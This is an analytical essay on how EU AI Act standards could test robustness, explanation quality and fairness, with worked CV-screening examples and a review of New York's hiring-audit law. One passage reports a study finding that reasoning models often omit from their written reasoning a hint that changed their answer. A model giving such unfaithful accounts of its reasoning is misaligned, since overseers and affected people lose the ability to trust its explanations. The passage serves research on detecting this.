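Changes in the conditions of use are harder to put into a formula than deliberate attacks, because nobody can list the allowed changes in advance. Testers usually measure how far performance falls on data from a second place. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers trained a network to detect tuberculosis, using chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They then compared its AUROC on other X-rays from that hospital with its AUROC on a collection from the United States. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

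Tamponi and colleagues describe the design but do not give the scores, which would need careful interpretation. The Shenzhen images came from confirmed cases of tuberculosis. The American labels referred to features associated with tuberculosis, and that collection also contained other lung abnormalities. A fall in AUROC could therefore result from different patients, different equipment, or a different definition of what the network was supposed to find. A fall between China and the United States would also be of little use in predicting what would happen in Poland.

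A provider of CV software would face the same difficulty. If the provider tests the software on Austrian applications and accuracy falls, the software may have trouble with the layout. But the test treats recruiters' past decisions as the correct answers, so accuracy could also fall because Austrian recruiters made different choices.

### Should each use have its own standard?

Tamponi and colleagues conclude that a general robustness standard would be inadequate. They argue that "robust" is an incomplete description unless it specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare the tuberculosis study with one on kidney cancer, where researchers tested a network on tissue images with six kinds of deliberate attack. Both systems are networks that detect disease in images, and both studies used AUROC,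 but neither team could have learned what it needed to know from the other's test.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a general standard for principles and vocabulary, and more specific standards beneath it that list the relevant disturbances for each field. A regularly updated collection of methods and benchmarks would support both, and providers could add their own experience to it. The Commission's standardisation request leaves room for this because it allows specifications for particular fields. The JRC favours general rules and wants additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general rules can be as clear and prescriptive as the JRC wants.

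The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy would take a lot of work. Annex III alone lists eight areas of use, and each new standard would need its own experts, public enquiry and assessment by the Commission. The general robustness standard is already late. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, an undated appeal, says the committee is "urgently looking for experts" on accuracy and robustness. Software that ranks both job applicants and university applicants might also have to pass two different tests of much the same ability.

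The comparison of the two medical systems also supports a broader conclusion than Tamponi and colleagues need. Both systems belong to health care, so a standard for health care would not have settled which test to use. If context matters as much as they argue, even a standard for each sector is too general, and the number of documents could grow almost without limit. Their shared collection of methods is meant to cover some of this variety. But providers' additions to it would be only informative, so relying on them would give a provider no presumption of conformity. Giving them legal force would bring back the slow procedure that the collection was designed to avoid.

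On the other hand, without specific rules, each provider has to draw up its own list of disturbances. If fifty companies sell CV-screening software, an authority has to judge fifty lists. A shared list makes sense where many similar products face the same known changes, as with CV screening or chest X-rays. For a rare use with two or three providers, writing one probably takes more work than it saves. Sector profiles, which are short supplements to a general standard, may be an easier way to provide shared lists.

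### What a certificate could truthfully state

Athalye and colleagues advise developers to make claims that others can test, which means stating the size of the alteration, how it is measured and how much the attacker knows. A truthful certificate for the leading CIFAR-10 model would state that it classified 93.6 percent of a named set of test images correctly, and that AutoAttack found no error on 75.28 percent of them when it had full access to the model and could change every colour value by up to eight steps. It would also state that a better attack could lower the second figure, and that the test did not include tilted pictures, other cameras or hardware faults.

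A certificate for the CV software in the earlier example could give the software version, the origin of the 100 test CVs, a description of the misspelling test, and the result, an average shift of eight places. It could not truthfully state that the software has the "appropriate" level of robustness that Article 15 requires. If a cited standard contained this test as its robustness clause, however, authorities would have to presume that the software meets that requirement.

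## Why measures of explanation quality disagree

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be understandable as well as robust, and understandability is even harder to measure. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. However, the instructions for use need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a product with no explanation feature can apparently comply. The Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. The 2026 amendment left both articles unchanged, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

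A rejected job applicant has a separate right under the European Commission's *Article 86*. If the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her fundamental rights, the employer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and of the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, demands explanations that let people challenge such decisions effectively.

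The European Commission requested standards on transparency and human oversight but did not list explainability as a separate item. A cited standard could therefore give a provider the presumption of conformity with Articles 13 and 14 without requiring any test of whether the product's explanations are correct. No standard can create a presumption for Article 86, which is outside the part of the Act that the presumption covers, so an employer who passes on the software's explanation has to defend it without one.

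The omission may be deliberate. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a JRC report on the draft Act, concluded that the law did not require every high-risk system to be explainable, that making them all explainable might not be feasible, and that few explanation methods were ready for standardisation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) still found no universally applicable definition of an explainable system.

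### Two correct explanations of one rejection

Feature attribution, a common kind of explanation, divides a system's score among the inputs, or features, that went into it. The usual way to divide it comes from game theory, where the Shapley value gives each player a fair share of what a team has earned. For feature i, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's real values and all the others have baseline values, which describe a person she is being compared with. The formula gives the average change in the score when feature i switches from its baseline value to its real value, taken over every possible order of switching the features.

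Suppose CV software scores applicants by multiplying their years of experience by their language test result out of ten, and shortlists everyone who scores at least 28. An applicant with four years and a test result of 5 scores 20, so the software rejects her. The provider could compare her with a typical applicant, who has six years of experience and a test result of 4, or with a typical shortlisted applicant, who has three years and a 10.

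| Baseline | Baseline score | Score with her experience only | Score with her test result only | Share of experience | Share of test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 24 | 16 | 30 | −9 | +5 |
| Typical shortlisted applicant | 30 | 40 | 15 | +7.5 | −17.5 |

In the first row, switching experience first lowers the score from 24 to 16, a change of −8. Switching it after the test result lowers the score from 30 to 20, a change of −10. Experience's share is the average, −9. The same calculation gives the other shares, and each pair adds up exactly to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline.

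Compared with the typical applicant, she failed because of her experience, and her test result helped, but compared with the typical shortlisted applicant, she failed because of her test result, and her experience helped. Both explanations are correct, and she could act on either one. Two more years of experience would raise her score to 30, and a test result of 7 would raise it to 28. Article 86 does not specify whom to compare her with, so an employer who expects a complaint could pick the reason that is harder to dispute.

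The most popular program for such calculations, SHAP, uses the average prediction over a set of data as its baseline. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) argues that its results are also easy to misread. The paper describes a doctor who uses a model of heart disease risk for a 43-year-old patient. The share of age is −0.22, and a plot of similar patients shows this share rising with age, so the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction falls instead, because changing a patient's age also changes the shares of other features, while the plot shows only the share of age. The doctor's conclusion is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate effect for each feature, and few complex models are additive.

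### Checking explanations against the model

An explanation should at least depend on the model it explains. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. The researchers replaced a trained network's internal values with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. This destroyed what the network had learned, so the maps should have changed. Some did, including those based on simple gradients. But the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers. These maps resembled the output of a program that only traces outlines. Viewers will probably find a highlighted outline of a bird convincing, so plausibility is a poor guide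 to construct validity here.

This check can expose an explanation that has little to do with the model, but it can't pick the best of those that pass. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 84 percent of whom had run into conflicting explanations in their work. They also applied six explanation methods to models for four datasets, on reoffending, credit, news articles and photographs. Their measures of agreement included how many of the most important features two methods shared and whether the methods ranked them in the same order. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners tended to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

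As the example of the rejected applicant shows, two explanations can differ without either being wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to measure faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input.

### Faithfulness metrics that rank in opposite orders

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three established metrics. For two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, an explanation is a short list of the features that mattered. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when the model receives only the listed features, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the model receives everything except the listed features, and a large fall is good.

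Suppose a hospital's software gives a nurse a 0.90 probability of being shortlisted. Her CV mentions ward experience, a nursing degree and a licence, and the degree counts for much more when combined with the licence. One explanation lists her experience and another lists her degree.

| Explanation | Probability with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
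|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Degree | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Experience scores higher than the degree on sufficiency, which measures whether a feature is enough for the result. The degree scores higher on comprehensiveness, which measures whether the result depends on the feature.

The third metric, infidelity, applies to numerical shares like those in the Shapley example. The tester changes the input x by random amounts I, uses the shares φ to predict how the score s will change, and averages the squared error:

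(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Such conflicts also occur in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly. The method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another, and some results depended heavily on settings whose effects the metrics' inventors had not documented. Deleting features also produces inputs unlike any that the model normally receives. If a CV is reduced to one line about a degree, the score may partly reflect how the software handles such unusual documents.

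A standards committee could still put a number in a clause, such as a minimum score on the Faithfulness Estimate, which *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies to tabular data. The tester changes features and checks whether the prediction moves as the explanation implies, which gives a score between −1 and 1. A clause requiring at least 0.7 would look precise, but a provider whose product failed could reasonably point to another published metric that it passed.

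Shanklin and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" leaves open what to compare, what counts as a good result, and how to combine the results, but that the explanation's purpose can settle some of these choices. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the "principal reasons". A bank had proposed selecting these reasons by their average Shapley-type contribution. The legal setting justified some of the choices in this procedure and left others open. European legislators or standards bodies could narrow the choices in the same way, for example by deciding whom a rejected applicant should be compared with.

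### When the model writes its own explanation

CV software built on a language model can produce an explanation that reads like a recruiter's notes. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider might show this text to the employer. Faithfulness also concerns whether this text reflects how the model reached its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average,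 and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages can't be used to judge current products, but the design is still useful. A laboratory could submit the same CV under a German and a Turkish name. If the ranking changes consistently and the written reasoning never mentions the name, the explanation has left out something that affected the ranking. This is stronger evidence than most faithfulness metrics provide, because the testers know what they changed. But the test covers only the influences they think of, and a provider who trains the model to mention names may improve the result without making the rest of the reasoning more faithful.

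### Faithful to the model, useful to a person

A perfectly faithful explanation may still not help anyone. A simple formula is its own complete and accurate explanation, so experiments with simple formulas can separate usefulness from faithfulness. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2021) reports several such experiments, with 3,800 participants in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated the price, while others saw only the result. The model used either two features or eight.

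Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The transparent model would therefore have scored better than the opaque one on a test of understanding but worse on a test of error correction.

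In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged reviews and solved law school admission questions with the help of an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations of individual answers made people more likely to accept those answers, right or wrong, and did not make the joint decisions more accurate than simply showing how confident the system was. Article 14 requires providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, which adding explanations could apparently make worse.

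Neither experiment involved professional recruiters, who may be harder to sway, but both are a good reason not to treat an explanation feature as evidence of effective oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which proposes a scheme for checking compliance, comes close to treating it that way. Its explainability check is whether the system gives understandable explanations using "recognised" techniques such as feature attribution, and both explanations of the applicant's rejection would probably pass.

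### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 offers

The main international document on explainability is TS 6254, a technical specification from September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so an explanation that suits a developer may not suit an applicant. The document describes what developers, users, auditors, regulators and affected people might want from explanations, and how to consider these aims from a system's design to its retirement. It then classifies and describes the available methods. A provider of CV software could use it to find possible methods and to record whom each explanation is for.

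The document is a guide to choosing methods, and its scope does not include a pass mark for explanation quality. The Commission has not cited it, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. Soler Garrido and colleagues criticised an earlier draft for listing methods without comparing their maturity or discussing their known limitations. That draft acknowledged that, for a number of methods, researchers did not yet know whether the explanations represented how the system had reached its decision. The published version has an annex on concerns and limitations. In the March 2025 draft, this annex covered problems including over-interpretation and excessive persuasion.

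In that March draft, ISO/IEC also distinguished two things an explanation may express. A rationale identifies what actually affected the decision. A justification gives reasons that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected it. If CV software rejects an applicant because of her postcode and then generates a text citing her limited experience, the text could count as a justification, and so as an explanation. Unless a standard based on these definitions explicitly required a rationale, a provider could comply with explanations that conceal the real cause.

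### Standardising the documentation instead

A standard could require documentation instead of scoring explanations. The provider would have to state which method and baseline the software uses, what its explanations mean, and where they fail. Günther and colleagues propose "explanation cards" for this purpose and suggest that the cards could help providers comply with Article 13.

One of their cards, based on old German data, advises a rejected loan applicant to increase her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that saving more will also work, provided she does not open a checking account, and that changing jobs may alter the result. The card for SHAP shows how much the prediction actually changes when someone varies one feature for similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor can see that the usual SHAP plot is misleading.

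The proposal is better than ordinary paperwork because an auditor can check the card's claims. With access to the loan software, the auditor can enter savings of 150 or 500 marks and see whether the software approves the loan. This check needs no general measure of explanation quality. A standard could also require providers to fix the baseline in advance, so that nobody can choose the most convenient reason after a complaint.

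Documentation of this kind may be nearly enough for Article 13, which is mainly about giving deployers the right information. It is less likely to be enough for Article 14, because a recruiter with 300 CVs to get through may never read the card. Soler Garrido and colleagues point out that simpler aids, such as well-calibrated confidence figures, can also help people interpret a system's output. A provider could compare these aids by placing known mistakes in a batch of rankings and counting how many the recruiters catch with explanations, with confidence figures alone, and with neither. A persuasive false explanation would lower that count, though it might well raise the recruiters' satisfaction with the product. The result would apply only to that interface and to similar recruiters.

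## Choosing among fairness measures that conflict

Bias is easier to quantify than robustness or explanation quality. Most measures of bias compare percentages between two groups, and anyone with the right records can calculate them. But a system can do well on one measure and badly on another, and some combinations of measures are mathematically impossible to satisfy. A committee that wants a test for bias therefore has to choose one idea of equal treatment or leave that choice to the provider.

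### Five ways to compare two groups

The main international document is ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021). It uses "bias" for any systematic difference in treatment, harmful or not. CV-screening software, for example, has to treat qualified and unqualified applicants differently to be useful. The report calls the harmful kind "unwanted bias". It does not define fairness, because views of what is fair vary with culture, politics and context.

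It does define four measures. The table adds predictive parity, which is common in research but not among the report's definitions.

| Measure | What has to be equal in both groups | In TR 24027? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who are shortlisted | Yes |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of qualified applicants who are shortlisted | Yes |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants who are shortlisted | Yes |
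| Equalised odds | Both of the previous two shares | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | No |

Different people have reason to care about different measures. A qualified applicant wants equality of opportunity. A recruiter may care more about predictive parity, since without it shortlisted applicants from one group are less likely to be qualified than those from the other. Demographic parity is the only measure that needs no record of who was qualified, so past recruiters' misjudgements can't distort it. But because it doesn't take qualifications into account, software could satisfy it by shortlisting the best applicants from one group and the same proportion of the other group at random.

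ISO/IEC leaves the choice of measure to the user, who should also set in advance the largest acceptable difference between groups ("delta"). The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), has the same text. It is a technical report, so it creates no presumption of conformity.

### Why no system can satisfy them all

Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p is qualified. This share is the base rate. The software misses some of the qualified people, and the share it misses is the false negative rate, FNR. It therefore shortlists p × (1 − FNR) × N qualified people. The positive predictive value, PPV, is another name for precision, the share of shortlisted people who are qualified. For each qualified person on the list there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people on the list.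 Dividing that by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This identity is associated with the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, cites her work and that of Kleinberg and colleagues for the finding that some fairness measures are incompatible. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups, and their false positive rates can match only if their base rates match or the software makes no false positives.

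Suppose the CV software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, and 1,000 people apply from each.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% |
| Share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
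| Share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 20% |

The provider can truthfully say that the software finds qualified people equally well in both groups, and that the same share of the people it shortlists from each group are qualified. A critic can truthfully reply that an unqualified person from Group 1 is four times as likely to get an interview as one from Group 2, and that people in Group 1 overall are two and a half times as likely to get one.

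The provider could answer the first complaint by cutting Group 1's false positive rate to 5 percent. The software would then shortlist only 25 unqualified people from Group 1, so about 94 percent of that group's shortlisted applicants would be qualified, against 80 percent in Group 2. It would satisfy equalised odds but no longer satisfy predictive parity, and recruiters might learn to trust shortlisted people from Group 2 less. Demographic parity would require larger changes. If the software shortlisted 350 people from each group, it would have to reject at least 150 qualified applicants from Group 1 and accept at least 150 unqualified ones from Group 2.

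More accurate software partly reduces the conflict. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates fall to 5 and 1.25 percent. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 4, but the ratio is still four to one because it depends only on the base rates. The better software would pass a rule that allowed a difference of five points, but it would do no better than the old version under a rule about ratios.

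The base rates also need to be measured accurately. If the 20 percent figure comes from recruiters who underrated Group 2, and practical work tests show that half its members are qualified, the conflict disappears. But if the difference is real, no experiment can determine whether equal chances for qualified people matter more than equal chances for everyone, because that is a choice of values, even when a committee of engineers makes it.

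Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, show how much the choice of fairness measure affects results on one real dataset. They trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, a common test case, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the data, women are about 0.36 times as likely as men to be in this high-income class. A classifier tuned to equality of opportunity had low error rates for both sexes but left a substantial gap between them in how often it predicted a high income. One tuned to demographic parity predicted a high income for 25.94 percent of women and 27.92 percent of men. A third equalised these rates within each occupation. Among people outside the top 5 percent by capital gains, it wrongly predicted a high income for 14.09 percent of women who earned $50,000 or less, but for only 1.20 percent of men who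 did. All three classifiers met a published definition of fairness to a reasonable degree, though these percentages reveal little about hiring because income is not the same as merit.

### Why EU law sets no number

Legislators could have chosen a fairness measure themselves, but EU non-discrimination law doesn't prescribe one, because its legal tests can't be reduced to a percentage. According to Meding, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, even if no discrimination was intended. Indirect discrimination arises when a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Such a criterion is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

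Suppose CV software gives a lot of weight to fluent German and shortlists applicants born abroad half as often as others. A court might well accept this for a speech therapist's post, but it probably would not accept the same disparity for a warehouse job where nobody needs to speak much. Meding adds that fundamental rights cannot be quantified and have to be balanced against one another case by case, and cites Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, researchers in law and technology, for the point that a seemingly objective number has to be interpreted in context. Those three also proposed a fairness metric designed to fit the case law of the Court of Justice, so they evidently think that statistics can help a judge, though not replace one.

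A provider who tunes the software to one fairness measure may create a legal problem. The simplest way to equalise a rate is to use a lower pass mark for one group. An applicant from the other group who misses the shortlist despite scoring higher than someone on it could then argue that the software treated him less favourably because of his sex or origin, which is close to the definition of direct discrimination. He would not necessarily win, because EU directives allow some measures in favour of disadvantaged groups. But a fairness standard that pushed providers towards such adjustments without addressing their legality would leave employers with the legal risk.

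Another gap, which ISO/IEC warns about, is that a system can show no bias by gender or by race and still be biased against a particular combination of the two. According to Meding, it is still unclear how far the Court of Justice recognises this kind of discrimination.

When the law sets no number, a provider can also calculate several measures and publish the one that looks best, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". For example, the software in the table above is perfectly equal on two of the five measures, so its provider could publish only those. A standard could prevent this without agreement on which measure is right, by requiring providers to report all five or to choose before they see the results.

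### What Article 10 adds

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to look for harmful biases in their data and act on them, but Meding notes that the Act doesn't define bias. The article covers training, validation and testing data, whereas the measures above all concern decisions. Even if the provider's records represented both groups perfectly, the software could still produce the table's unequal results, because the groups differ in the records too. So a provider can meet the article's requirements for representative data without learning which rates should be equal.

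The article would still require a provider to act on finding that the records contained hardly any women over 50, or that postcodes served as a substitute for ethnic origin. In its original 2023 request, the Commission asked for procedures to deal with the second problem, "proxy discrimination", according to Davis and Schmidt (2025) in *Standardised bias?*.

Davis and Schmidt also doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle questions of value, and add that such different interests may be unable to reach a consensus. They think the two documents on data and unwanted bias that the committee JTC 21 had already approved avoid tackling the question directly. Both are technical documents, not standards. Davis and Schmidt admit that criticising the legislators is easier than finding a better solution within the Act's design. Parliament could have written "equality of opportunity, within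 five points" into the Act, but the same threshold would then have applied to speech therapists, warehouse staff, loans and university places.

### Bias unwanted by whom?

The committee is due to give its answer in prEN 18283, the draft standard on managing bias. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* confirms that the Commission requested the standard to support the rules on data. The draft has advanced since the spring, when trade unions were commenting on a working version, and DIN, the German standards body, now sells a version dated November 2026 (*Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, 2026).

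The scope covers bias from the design of the algorithm as well as from data. It "includes bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against what those companies have specified for the system, and refers to the AI Act as the context. In February, ETUC described the scope as bias that the provider "or" deployer does not intend.

Read literally, either version lets companies define the property that the standard is supposed to measure. ISO/IEC gives the example of a CV program that favours years of continuous service and so marks down people who took time off to care for relatives. If the provider specified that unbroken employment is a plus, the program does what the provider wanted, and the provider could argue that the standard doesn't cover the carers' disadvantage. A court would ask whether the preference for continuous service has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate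 way to pursue it, not whether the provider wanted it.

The word "and" also causes difficulty when only one party objects to a bias. For example, an employer may deliberately set the software to prefer younger applicants when the provider dislikes that preference. The November wording does not clearly cover this bias, although it is probably the kind that the law is most concerned about.

A more charitable reading is probably closer to what the drafters mean. Every classifier treats some people differently from others, so a standard has to separate the differences that nobody should try to remove from the rest, which international standards already call "unwanted". The word "includes" doesn't exclude other biases, and the reference to the AI Act may bring in those that Article 10 describes, whether or not a company minds them. Even so, a scope that named those biases directly would be safer,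 because the provider would then start from the law rather than its own specification.

If the Commission cites the standard and its Annex Z lists it as covering everything in Article 10 about bias, a provider might gain a presumption of conformity for biases that the standard never required it to look for. The Commission could avoid this with a precise annex or a restriction. Article 10 is about data, so the clauses on algorithm design may not give any presumption unless the annex links them to another requirement, such as the duty in Article 9 to manage risks to fundamental rights.

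### New York fixes a metric

New York City chose the fairness measure by rule. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 of 2021 in July 2023. The law lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary.

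The metric is the impact ratio. For software that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For software that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample in place of the selection rate. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

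The impact ratio is demographic parity expressed as a ratio, so the city made the value choice that European legislators avoided. But because the city set no minimum ratio, an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students acting as job seekers check 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 percent). These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the software's output is the sole basis for a decision, weighs more than any other criterion, or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, so two with identical software can reach opposite answers. Wright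 and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a report doesn't show whether the employer had to publish one.

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, judged the enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's department had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. A better metric would not have prevented these failures, because they concern the scope and policing of the law.

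### What the impact ratio misses

The published audits are better evidence about the metric. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. But employers with bad results had good reason not to publish them, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. No federal body had promised employers protection if their own audit revealed a problem.

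Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that these were incomplete evaluations of bias. One reason was that the metrics do not reflect how employers use the tools. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

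Missing data can have a similar effect. Say an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 45 advance, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and five of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would drop to 33 percent and the ratio to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many of the tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for such missing data.

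They also criticise audits that pool data without explaining how. The following invented figures show why this matters.

| | Men advancing | Women advancing | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 32 of 100 (32%) | 51 of 100 (51%) | 1.59 |

Women do worse than men in each job, yet the software appears to favour them in the combined figures because most women applied for the job with more openings. ISO/IEC lists this effect, called Simpson's paradox, as a source of bias in data.

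A fixed formula therefore left many choices open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also leave out certain periods if they disclose the omission. A European standard that named a metric but not the population, the cut-off point or the treatment of missing data would have the same weakness.

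New York offers little guidance on what a presumption of conformity would do to such a metric. Employers there had a reason to avoid the test, because publishing a good ratio didn't shift any burden of proof and publishing a bad one invited lawsuits. A provider who follows a cited European standard gains legal protection, so more firms would use a test included in one, and they would have more to lose if it were replaced. Enforcement also differs, since the AI Act places the main duties on providers and lets authorities demand their files. New York's low publication rate is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in Europe, and its law's short history doesn't show whether a metric becomes harder to change once firms rely on it for protection.

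### The four-fifths rule

The figure of 0.8 comes from American federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact". Gerchick and colleagues note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that combats discrimination at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Wright and colleagues say the rule is so ingrained in hiring that employers and developers aim to meet it anyway, which may be another reason so many published ratios in New York exceed 0.8.

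The four-fifths rule does not depend on the number of applicants. Suppose software advances men and women with the same probability, one half, and 20 of each apply. By chance alone, one group's rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 46 percent of the time. Now suppose 10,000 of each apply, and 50 percent of the men and 41 percent of the women advance. The ratio is 0.82, so the rule is not triggered, although about 900 more men than women advance and the difference is certainly not due to chance.

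It also doesn't account for qualifications. The software in the first example, which treated qualified people in both groups alike, has an impact ratio of 0.4. To reach 0.8 without shortlisting fewer people from Group 1, it would have to shortlist 400 people from Group 2, at least half of them unqualified according to the records.

These faults would be serious in a pass mark, but the rule was designed as a warning. A low ratio leads to questions, and the employer can answer that the sample was small or that the criterion is necessary for the job, while a high ratio doesn't establish that the employer acted lawfully. Under a presumption of conformity, the pass has the legal effect, and the authority has to find reasons to doubt it. If a European standard used the same 0.8 as its bias threshold, the software that advances 900 more men than women would pass, and its provider would have no questions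 to answer unless an authority found evidence of its own.

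## Why a weak test is hard to replace once the law relies on it

If a European standard adopted 0.8 as its bias threshold, researchers might publish a better test within a few years. Providers could still keep using the old one for much longer because it gives them a presumption of conformity. This lock-in could come from the cost of switching, products tuned to the test, weaker reasons to look for a better one, or other standards that copied the test. Nobody can observe it under the AI Act yet, since the first citation dates from October 2026. Older tests of cigarettes, cars and oximeters have a longer record, but it helps to decide what would count as evidence of lock-in before looking at them.

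### The cost of switching

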